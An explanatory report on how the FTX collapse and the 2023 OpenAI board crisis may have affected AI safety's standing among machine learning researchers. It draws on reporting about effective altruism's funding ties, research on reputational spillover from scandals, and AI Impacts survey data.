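# How the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis affected AI safety's standing with machine learning researchers

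## The two events and AI safety's ties to effective altruism

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had spent billions of dollars of customers' deposits. OpenAI is the company that makes ChatGPT. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned five days later. Both events are linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and time. Bankman-Fried was one of its most famous donors, and at least two of the four directors who voted Altman out had close ties to it. Reducing the risk from artificial intelligence is one of EA's main causes, so both events reflected on the people who work on that risk, though almost none of them had any part in either.

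It is harder to establish how machine learning (ML) researchers, here meaning people who publish at the main ML conferences or do technical research at AI companies, whatever they think of AI risk, reacted to this. No known study has asked them whether either event changed their opinion of safety advocates, meaning people who argue publicly that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. The evidence is indirect, and interpreting it requires knowing how researchers regarded AI safety before November 2022 and what happened in each case, which differs somewhat from what people believed at the time.

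### Money and people

EA took shape around 2010 and at first concentrated on animal welfare and global poverty. Worry about an AI catastrophe became central later, according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023). Part of the reason is longtermism, an influential view within EA that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care a great deal about anything that could cut human history short, even if it is unlikely.

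AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, here especially the loss of control over very capable ones. AI ethics is research on present harms such as bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers, and largely involves different people. Semafor's reporter, who spent months trying to understand the safety researchers' arguments, found that groups linked to effective altruism were cut off from the older civil-society work on those present harms. An ML researcher with a low opinion of AI safety and its advocates may therefore still care a good deal about AI ethics.

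The ideas of AI safety started outside EA. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces them to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and to a handful of academics who took them up, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Federal agencies had little interest in the subject, so researchers sought funding from donors who shared their worry, most of whom came from EA.

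The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which draws on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* lists some of the sums it gave: at least $30 million to OpenAI in its early years, $55 million to create the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and more than $11 million in 2022 to Effective Ventures, a charity that houses EA projects. Holden Karnofsky, an Open Philanthropy executive, also sat on OpenAI's board. His wife co-founded Anthropic, a rival company started by a group of researchers who left OpenAI, and he stepped down to avoid a conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to CSET, took his place.

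Training depended on the same donors. Young researchers often enter the field through programmes such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs them with mentors. Transformer reports that a tight circle of EA-aligned donors funds MATS and several other programmes. It also notes that EA accounts for only a small part of the work on global health or animal welfare but dominates AI safety, partly because it entered the field so early. Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, belongs to this circle, so the outlet had no obvious motive to exaggerate. Its description dates from late 2025. In 2022 the field was smaller and had fewer funders, so the dependence is unlikely to have been weaker.

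### How academics saw the field before November 2022

Most academic ML researchers ignored AI safety or looked down on it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment (the technical work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values) and the community around it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared this attitude to the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". These are two people's impressions, given about three years after FTX collapsed, so they are weak evidence of what the whole profession thought. But both know the academic side well, and the complaints they and others report are specific.

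Many of ML researchers' complaints about AI safety concern how the field publishes. Much alignment research appears first on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, which shares many members with EA. In a 2023 post there, Krueger listed the reasons non-academic safety researchers gave him for staying away from ML conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write ML papers, and they were too busy. Some claims popular on the forum also hurt its reputation, such as the idea that AIs might make decisions based on what other, imagined AIs would do. Krueger wrote that such claims led some established academics to place LessWrong's users at the peak of "mount stupid", where confidence is highest and knowledge lowest. More recently, language processing researchers have complained that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering published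 methods.

A researcher who dismissed AI safety in 2024 may well have dismissed it in 2019, before either event, for the same reasons, which had nothing to do with FTX or OpenAI's board. AI safety's reputation among academics was already so low that the two events could do only limited further damage. Its standing was probably higher inside the AI companies, since OpenAI and DeepMind had employed alignment researchers for years.

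### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried had ties to EA before he became rich. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he told William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, that he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by earning a lot of money and giving most of it away. Deccan Herald retold this story in the days after the collapse. Bankman-Fried went into finance and then crypto, where he founded the hedge fund Alameda Research and later FTX.

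In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body for longtermist causes, with MacAskill among its advisers. By the autumn it had pledged about $160 million, much of it to AI safety and related work. Its parent, the FTX Foundation, said in October 2022 that it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund, but Deccan Herald could not establish how much of this had reached recipients and how much was due in later instalments. There was no endowment. Bankman-Fried called his giving "more of a pay-as-we-go thing", so the grants depended on FTX's finances. The foundation's directors were the head of Alameda and two FTX executives, so no outsider had a say in running it.

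FTX's founder also invested in Anthropic, leading its $580 million funding round in April 2022. His fortune therefore funded both safety charities and a commercial laboratory that competed for ML researchers.

FTX collapsed in about ten days. At the start of November a press report raised doubts about Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX could not pay them because it had passed billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. On 10 November MacAskill and four colleagues resigned from the Future Fund, warning that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. MacAskill wrote on Twitter about the goodwill Bankman-Fried had gained from EA's ideas: "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." Moskovitz wrote that he did not yet know how the movement would repair the damage.

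A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The effect of FTX's collapse is hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. A change in how researchers talked about AI risk between 2022 and 2023 could easily be due more to ChatGPT than to the fraud. The conviction also came fifteen days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so journalists had the first scandal fresh in mind when they wrote about the second.

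### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it needed more money than donors would give, it created a for-profit subsidiary and raised $1 billion from Microsoft, but the non-profit's board kept full control. The board's duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system better than humans in all areas, would benefit everyone came before investors' interests. OpenAI's website told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

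By November 2023, departures had reduced the board to six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

Accounts differ on how many of the directors who voted against Altman belonged to EA. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* names two, Toner and McCauley. McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, and both women were on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another EA-linked organisation. Semafor adds D'Angelo, who had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and voiced similar concerns about AI. Two seems the fairer count, because D'Angelo's ties were to a donor and an opinion. OpenAI had told a journalist that September that "none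 of our board members are effective altruists". Semafor calls the views on AI of Sutskever, the fourth vote against Altman, generally sympathetic to EA, but lists no post in the movement for him.

The crisis ran as follows:

- **Friday 17 November.** The board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman, who lost his board seat in the same decision, quit in solidarity. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for the moment.
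- **Saturday 18 November.** At a staff meeting that Platformer places on this day, Sutskever defended the dismissal as a step the board had to take if OpenAI's AGI was to be one that "benefits all of humanity". Some employees took him to mean that the company was moving too fast. Later in the day the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication.
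- **Sunday 19 November.** The board appointed Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.
- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research division, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them. Sutskever changed sides. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote.
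- **Tuesday 21 November.** OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

By then many people believed a simpler story, that safety-minded effective altruists had tried to stop the company. Understanding AI's article, published that Monday, said the four directors presumably believed they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI. The investor Vinod Khosla, in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Khosla had money in OpenAI and a reason to be angry, but Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had put millions into EA-linked non-profits and AI start-ups, also took EA to be the motive. He told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". Platformer's writer thought the affair had made "AI safety folks" look like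 laughingstocks, in an article that also quoted Lightcap's and Shear's denials.

The denials were public before the end of the week but made little difference, probably largely because the board never said what Altman had been less than candid about. People guessed at the reason from what they knew about the directors. Robison (2023) noted in December that Toner, an academic little known outside her field, had quickly gained a bad reputation online.

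### What came out later

In March 2024 OpenAI announced the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board had hired. The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. They found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board's public statement of 17 November had described its reasons accurately. They faulted the directors for acting in haste, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The review concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

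The company released only this summary of the report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, and it stood to benefit from a finding that safety was not the issue. The finding would be weak evidence on its own, but the people who lost the dispute give much the same account of the cause. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. According to PYMNTS, she also said that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's start-up fund and had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded by pointing to the law firm's review.

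More evidence came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports the testimony of May 2026. Toner said that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern in Altman's behaviour, concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that the process began when Sutskever came to her with concerns. Sutskever, who had already given a deposition in 2025, confirmed in court that he wrote the 2023 memo to the board which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said that he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Sutskever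 had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes recorded testimony in which Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person "completely the opposite".

Altman disputes all of this. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he spoke of misunderstandings. Musk's lawyers had every reason to draw out the most damaging testimony about Altman. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the case was about OpenAI's founding mission, and the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

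A month before the testimony, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had published a long investigation in The New Yorker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that it drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left to co-found Anthropic, and that some directors had read the documents as proof that Altman, a man entrusted with humanity's future, could not be trusted. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of OpenAI, highlights Microsoft's release of an early version of ChatGPT in India before it had completed a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning the release, and McCauley heard of it from an employee in passing. Mowshowitz also dismisses the WilmerHale review as "mostly fake", arguing that it looked only for narrow, possibly criminal misconduct.

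This is good evidence against an EA coup. The complaint started with Sutskever, Murati shared much of it, and neither came from EA. The record suggests a dispute about Altman's candour, though safety was part of it. Some of what he allegedly kept from the directors concerned safety reviews, and they cared so much about his honesty because they thought the technology could be catastrophic. But the review came almost four months after the event, and the sworn testimony more than two years after it. ML researchers who formed their opinion of safety advocates during that November week based it on the coup story, which could damage the advocates' reputation whether or not it was true.

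### A donor's crime and a disputed decision

A court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. AI safety researchers took his money and EA's leaders lent him credibility, but the researchers did not run FTX or take part in the theft. At OpenAI, two board members with EA ties lawfully used their power to help dismiss Altman, and people disagree about whether they used it well.

The two cases therefore raise different doubts. FTX raises doubts about EA's judgement of character, its dependence on a few rich men, and whether a philosophy of maximising good makes fraud easier to excuse. An ML researcher could take the worst view on all three and think no less of a safety paper. The OpenAI crisis concerned ML researchers more directly. It happened at the best-known company in their field, it threatened the jobs of hundreds of their colleagues, and in the version most people heard, the board's motive was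 concern about AI risk. It also raised doubts about effective altruists' competence. Semafor's reporter wrote that they seemed more effective on message boards than in boardrooms, a jibe that applies even if the board had good reasons.

The FTX collapse did financial damage that the OpenAI crisis did not. The bankruptcy took away grants that people had already planned their work around, and a bankruptcy estate can demand the return of money already paid. A safety project that shrank in 2023 may have run out of money without losing its reputation among ML researchers.

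## How scandals harm people who took no part in them

If the FTX collapse and the OpenAI crisis hurt AI safety's standing, the harm was mostly reputational spillover, a loss of standing by people or organisations that took no part in a wrong but have links to those who did. Economists and sociologists have measured spillover elsewhere, mostly in biomedical research, where hundreds of retractions serve as small scandals with exact dates. Their results cannot establish what ML researchers thought, but they give some idea of how large this kind of harm is and who usually bears it.

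### How much bystanders lose

*Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) started from 1,104 retracted biomedical papers and measured how each retraction affected citations to other papers on the same narrow topic. The economists found about 60,000 of these related papers using the keywords that professional indexers attach to medical papers, leaving out any that shared an author with the retracted one. They compared each related paper with the articles printed just before and after it in the same journal issue. The related papers lost about 6% of their citations relative to the comparison articles, while the retracted papers themselves lost 69%. The gap between the related papers and the comparison articles appeared only after the retraction, and it kept widening.

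Fewer people entered these fields as well. The coefficients in *Retractions* imply about 27% fewer new papers than in comparison fields, and about 74% less funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The 74% figure is hard to trust because a "field" here averages only four or five papers a year, so a few grants can change its funding a lot. But funding clearly fell by more than publication did.

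Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Guilt by association*, studied personal links rather than shared topics. They took 36 misconduct cases from the US Office of Research Integrity and followed 856 scientists who had written papers with the culprits in the five years before the findings. They excluded anyone who had worked on the fraudulent papers, and left the others' joint papers with the culprit out of the analysis. The comparison group was 1,149 past co-authors of scientists with similar NIH grants. After the findings came out, the innocent co-authors' papers drew 8–9% fewer citations than the comparison group's. These co-authors published as much as before, so the drop was not caused by people giving up. It began about a year before the official findings, and Hussinger and Pellens attribute this timing to rumours.

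None of these co-authors knew that the partner they chose would turn out to be a fraud. Hussinger and Pellens cite an earlier study of Hollywood during the Red Scare, which found that having worked with someone on the blacklist similarly reduced actors' chances of a film role. People who accepted an FTX Future Fund grant in the summer of 2022 were in much the same position.

The closest parallel to FTX comes from Swedish finance. In 2002 and 2003 newspapers reported that Skandia, one of the country's biggest financial groups, had paid $20 million or more in illegal bonuses and let managers' relatives rent flats cheaply. Greve, Stefan Jonsson and Takako Fujiwara-Greve studied the effect on mutual funds, as Greve describes in *On the loss of legitimacy and contagion of scandals*. The group's fund management company had done nothing wrong, Greve explains in *The Skandia scandal*, since all the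 trouble was at the insurance firm that owned it. Customers still took their money out of it, and out of fund companies that belonged to other, innocent insurers. Skandia needed three years to recover, by Greve's account. The funds that lost the most customers did not earn lower returns, so the customers who left had not spotted bad managers, and some of them missed a period of unusually good returns.

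### What makes the harm larger

Retractions do more damage when they follow misconduct than when they follow an honest mistake. Azoulay and colleagues found that when a retracted paper's results were worthless, neighbouring papers lost 7.8% of their citations if the authors had cheated, and on average nothing if they had made an honest mistake. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) found a similar difference for the retracted authors themselves. It compared 376 US medical faculty members who had a paper retracted with 759 who had not, counting only citations to their earlier, sound work on other topics. These citations fell by 17.6% after misconduct and by 8.2% after a mistake.

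Some dishonesty, however, does not harm others in the same field. Plagiarism usually leaves a paper's results valid, and *Retractions* shows no measurable loss for the field in such cases. FTX's fraud also left the results of safety research valid, which is a reason to expect that ML researchers kept citing it. The Swedish case suggests otherwise, because that scandal harmed people who took no part in it even though flats and bonuses had no bearing on how well anyone managed a fund.

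Scandals also do more harm to those who visibly resemble the people or organisations involved. The papers closest in topic to a retracted one bore most of the loss, and those that had cited it lost 14.8%. In Sweden, firms that more closely resembled Skandia in organisation or line of business lost more, while independent fund managers and funds with foreign owners gained customers. FTX resembled AI safety only in its founder's philosophy and in where his money went, so a safety group with no EA label and no FTX grant had some protection. It had less protection after the OpenAI crisis, because Toner and McCauley appeared to share safety advocates' view of AI.

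Prominence has a less regular effect. In *The Career Effects of Scandal* eminent scientists lost more than obscure ones, but only after misconduct. The explanation offered there is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Let p be the probability, in the eyes of the scientific community, that a scientist is reliable. Let α be how many times more often unreliable scientists have retractions than reliable ones do. After a retraction the probability becomes

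p / (p + (1 − p)α)

A mistake is weak evidence of unreliability, so α is low. With α = 2, a scientist whom colleagues thought 90% likely to be reliable falls to 82%, and one at 30% falls to 18%. Fraud is much stronger evidence. With α = 25, the scientist at 90% falls to 26% and the one at 30% falls to 2%, so the more trusted scientist now loses far more.

Knowing a culprit is much weaker evidence of unreliability than taking part in the wrongdoing, so for bystanders α should be close to 1 and the loss small. The studies of neighbours and co-authors found roughly this. The formula also applies to academics who looked down on AI safety before 2022. Someone who gave its advocates a 10% chance of being reliable could lower that estimate by at most ten percentage points. Researchers who thought well of the advocates, or were undecided, could lower theirs much further.

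Hussinger and Pellens got a different result on prominence. They found that the harm to past co-authors came mainly from culprits with relatively few citations. The size of the scandal made no clear difference, whether measured by the number of papers affected, their citations or the prestige of the journal. All their cases were serious enough for a federal finding of misconduct, which may hide an effect of size. Publicity did matter in Sweden, where withdrawals peaked when press coverage of Skandia was heaviest. Heavy coverage is therefore probably a safer predictor of harm than a culprit's fame, though the FTX and OpenAI cases had both.

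A bystander's own reputation offers some protection. The least-cited quarter of the innocent co-authors lost 34% of their citations, the next quarter 20% and the next 11%, while the most-cited quarter had no statistically significant loss. If AI safety followed this pattern, the scandals would have harmed students and newcomers most and left Stuart Russell more or less unharmed.

### Why people keep their distance

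After a fraud, scientists might avoid a topic because they have learned that it is less promising than it looked, or because they fear for their own reputations. Azoulay and colleagues could not fully separate the two motives, but one of their comparisons suggests that fear plays a part. Academics cited papers related to the retracted ones about 5% less, while authors at private firms cited them almost as much as before. Both groups reduced their citations of the retracted papers themselves by the same amount. Company scientists depend less on academics' esteem, so they had less to fear from being associated with a tainted topic.

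This suggests that university researchers would react more strongly to FTX than researchers at AI companies would. The prediction is weak because industry researchers publish at the same conferences as academics and care about their standing there. It may not hold at all for the OpenAI crisis, because company researchers had colleagues whose jobs were at stake.

The people closest to a culprit can distance themselves the most. *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct* summarises research on 210 scientists at US universities who faced public allegations between 1998 and 2019. Citations of the accused fell most among their closest co-authors, especially the men. By analogy, people inside AI safety had the strongest motive to drop the EA label after FTX.

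According to *Legitimacy as Feeling* (2014), a theoretical paper on organisations, people who find a body hard to assess rely on their feelings about its better-known affiliates. The paper is about schemes such as the United Nations Global Compact, in which companies promise to follow principles of good business. But an ML researcher who has heard of Bankman-Fried and has never read an alignment paper might well judge AI safety by their feelings about him.

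### Four routes to AI safety

The two events could have affected AI safety through money, doubt, labels or the arguments of its critics.

The FTX collapse, unlike the OpenAI board crisis, cost projects money, which could harm them even if nobody thought less of them. A project that lost its grant, or faced a demand from the bankruptcy estate for repayment (a clawback), might lose staff, shorten its contracts or stop taking students.

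A researcher who doubts safety advocates has really changed their opinion of them. After FTX, the doubt is about the advocates' honesty or judgement of character, and after the OpenAI crisis it is about their competence. A researcher can have either doubt and still believe that AI is dangerous.

Label avoidance means no longer describing oneself as part of EA while keeping the same work and beliefs. Expecting others to think badly of the label is enough to cause this, even if that expectation is wrong. To outsiders, it can look as if many people are leaving EA even if nobody has changed their mind or their job.

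The scandals also gave people who already disliked EA, or thought AI risk a fantasy, two vivid examples to cite. None of the studies above measured this effect, but Khosla's attack on the OpenAI directors' "religion" illustrates it. Existing critics speak up more, but there aren't necessarily more of them, so a count of hostile articles would exaggerate the change in opinion.

Each route should leave different traces:

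| Route | Surveys | Applications | Joint work | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost money | No change in opinion of advocates or of AI risk | Interest holds up, but programmes have fewer places | Projects that relied on FTX grants shrink, then recover if other donors step in | No change |
| Doubt about judgement or honesty | Trust in advocates falls; concern about AI risk may not | Fewer, above all from people with other good options in ML | ML researchers decline to collaborate even when money is available | Some people leave EA and its projects altogether |
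| Avoidance of the EA label | Fewer people identify with EA; concern about AI risk holds up | Programmes with an EA name lose applicants to those without one | Continues, under neutral names | EA disappears from biographies and websites while the work stays the same |
| Ammunition for critics | The average barely moves; critics become more hostile | Little change | Little change, since critics seldom collaborated before | Advocates face more questions about EA, and some drop the label |

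A scandal can harm uninvolved people in several ways at once, and some of these have similar effects. For example, a joint project that ended in 2023 might have lost either its grant or its academic partner's goodwill. Checking whether collaborations that never had FTX money also ended would help distinguish the two. Timing also helps a little, because a fall in collaboration that began only after November 2023 is very unlikely to be due to the lost grants.

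### ChatGPT and the missing comparison group

ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so soon after the bankruptcy that no survey or admissions round could measure the effect of FTX alone. It showed people who had never followed the field how powerful language models were, and interest in the risks of AI rose with it. In 2023, well-known researchers warned about advanced AI in open letters. All this should have increased applications to safety programmes, collaboration with safety researchers and willingness to speak about the subject, all of which spillover would reduce.

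The retraction studies avoid this problem because they have comparison groups. If biomedical citations rise in a given year, they also rise for the comparison articles from the same journal issue, so the difference between the two groups still shows the harm. Coincidences around any single retraction also tend to average out across 1,104 retractions. For AI safety, there are only two events and no obvious comparison field that ChatGPT lifted by the same amount but that had no link to EA.

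AI ethics is the closest field to compare with AI safety, but it is a poor comparison. ChatGPT probably affected it differently, and it may have gained from EA's troubles, as independent Swedish fund managers gained from Skandia's. If 100 students moved from AI safety to AI ethics, the difference between the fields would change by 200, so the comparison would overstate AI safety's loss. Comparing safety programmes with and without an EA name has the same problem, since applicants can switch between them.

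Without a comparison group, growth after a scandal is not evidence that the scandal did no harm. In an invented example, a training programme receives 1,000 applications in 2022. Interest created by ChatGPT would have raised that to 2,500 in 2023, but spillover from the FTX collapse puts off a fifth of those people, so the programme receives 2,000. Because applications have doubled, its organisers conclude that the scandal did them no damage, although they would have had 500 more applicants without it.

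The observed doubling is the product of two unknown effects, here 2.5 for ChatGPT and 0.8 for FTX. The total would be the same if ChatGPT had doubled applications and FTX had no effect (2 × 1), if ChatGPT had quadrupled them and FTX had put off half the applicants (4 × 0.5), or even if publicity from the scandal had attracted applicants (1.6 × 1.25). Choosing between these explanations requires an independent estimate of ChatGPT's effect, which can't be derived from the total.

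Totals can also hide a change in who applies, and the question here is what ML researchers think. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of the 1,000 applicants in 2022 were ML researchers, but only 80 of the 2,000 in 2023. Applications would have doubled while the number from ML researchers fell by a fifth. A fall in the total would be just as ambiguous, because a programme that had lost its FTX grant might advertise less, offer fewer places and receive fewer applications without anyone thinking worse of it.

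## Surveys of machine learning researchers before and after the events

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has surveyed ML researchers four times. One round closed three months before FTX collapsed, the next took place between the collapse and the OpenAI crisis, and the most recent came a year after the crisis. Each time, AI Impacts asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority. The share who said yes rose from 68% in 2022 to 72% in 2024, so there is no sign that either event turned ML researchers against the subject. They may still have come to distrust the people who campaign on it, even while wanting more safety research.

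### The same question in four surveys

AI Impacts defines AI safety research as any AI-related work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making them more capable. It asks survey respondents how much society should prioritise this research compared with now, on a scale from "much less" to "much more". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers from the first three rounds. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures given here for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

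| Round | Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | Answers to this question | Want more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | six years before FTX collapsed | 352 | 21% | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,329 | 70% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | not given by Portfolio | 72% |

Far fewer people answered this question than took the survey, because AI Impacts gives each person a random selection of the questions to keep the questionnaire short. In 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 replied. It then removed nearly 500 whom it had invited by mistake.

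The 2023 fieldwork ended 24 days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so of the two events, that round can reflect only the FTX collapse. It took place during Bankman-Fried's trial, which ended in his conviction nine days after the survey closed, so FTX was in the news while researchers responded. October 2023 was therefore a good time to detect any effect the scandal still had on opinion of AI safety research a year later.

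Two of the percentages also appear with slightly different values. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) gives 47% for the 2016 round, while Grace's later paper gives 49%. With 167 answers, the gap is two to four people, which rounding or a different treatment of incomplete answers could easily produce. The 2022 figure is sometimes given as 69%, a difference that could be a single person.

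AI Impacts had always illustrated its definition of safety research with four examples, but in 2023 it showed half of the respondents a fifth, about bias in AI systems. Bias is a concern of AI ethics, so the new example could have led people who care little about losing control of AI to support safety research. Grace and colleagues found that it made no difference to the answers and combined the two groups.

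The population surveyed also changed. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the previous year, and in 2023 it contacted researchers who had published at six venues. The 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample, so adding venues probably had little effect on the comparison.

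### How large a change the surveys would miss

Support rose by two percentage points between 2022 and 2023. To see how much of this could be chance, take the standard error of the difference between two independent percentages:

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 263 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 1,329) ≈ 0.031

The 95% interval extends about six points either side of the estimate, from a fall of four points to a rise of eight. This rules out a collapse in support for safety research after FTX, but not a small decline.

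A real fall of six points in support would have had only an even chance of being statistically significant. For an 80% chance, the usual target when planning a study, support would have had to fall by about nine points. Because there were only 263 answers in 2022, even an unlimited number in 2023 would have lowered that threshold only to eight points.

A nine-point fall would be a large effect for a scandal that many respondents may never have connected with AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of ML researchers knew in October 2023 that FTX's founder had paid for AI safety work. Support would have fallen by nine points only if nearly a third of that group had switched from wanting more safety research to not wanting more. If a tenth of the group had switched, support would have fallen by three points, which is too small a change to detect.

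The comparison between surveys before and after the OpenAI crisis is somewhat more precise. If the same proportion of respondents saw the question in 2024 as in 2023, about 760 people answered it, and the change between the two rounds lies between a fall of two points and a rise of six. A drop of about six points would probably have been visible. More people had heard about Altman's dismissal than about FTX's grants, so any effect would also have been less diluted by respondents who were unaware of the event.

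By far the biggest change came before either event, with support rising by 19 points between 2016 and 2022 (interval roughly 10 to 28). Much of that rise may have happened by 2019, when Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 took part, and 68% said that AI safety should be prioritized more than it was. Zhang's team described AI safety as work on making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at behaving as their operators intend. Hardly anyone in ML opposes robustness, so this wording may have attracted more support than AI Impacts' wording would have in the same year.

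If the two questions are roughly comparable, support has stood at about 70% since 2019. FTX's collapse can't have caused a levelling-off that began three years earlier. FTX may have lowered support and ChatGPT's release may have raised it by about the same amount in 2023, but support was already flat, so its steady level doesn't require two offsetting effects.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Answers to one question did become less pessimistic after the FTX collapse. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The share who gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%. With 559 answers in 2022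 and 2,704 in 2023, the confidence interval for the ten-point fall is about 5 to 15 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The fall in the average probability of extremely bad outcomes fits poorly with the view that FTX discredited warnings about AI, though it is a reasonable place to look for evidence. The median respondent gave these outcomes 5% in both years, the same figure that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports for 2016. The combined average probability of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes also fell somewhat in 2023, and it is hard to see why a fraud would make anyone less hopeful about AI.

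Different completion rates may explain why the average probability of disaster was lower in 2023 than in 2022. Only 73% of participants finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. People with little interest in the future of AI are presumably the most likely to give up halfway, and Grace's team found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of disaster. The 2022 average may therefore have been too high, and the 2023 average closer to what researchers thought all along. The same bias could have inflated the 68% who wanted more safety research in 2022, in which case support rose by more than the two points measured.

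Estimates moved the other way after the OpenAI crisis. AI Impacts separately asks researchers about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio, the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. AI improved a good deal in the meantime, which is enough to explain the rise, so the rise isn't evidence that the crisis made anyone more worried. But the crisis is unlikely to have persuaded many researchers that the danger was imaginary, given that the median rose.

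In October 2023 AI Impacts first asked which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. A pace faster than the current one was chosen by 39%, and a slower one by 35%. In December 2024 each was chosen by 34%, and the share who wanted "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9%. Most people heard that OpenAI's cautious directors had tried to slow down a company in a hurry, so a backlash against the directors should have made faster progress more popular. Support for it fell instead, though the changes are small and there are no 2022 figures to compare them with.

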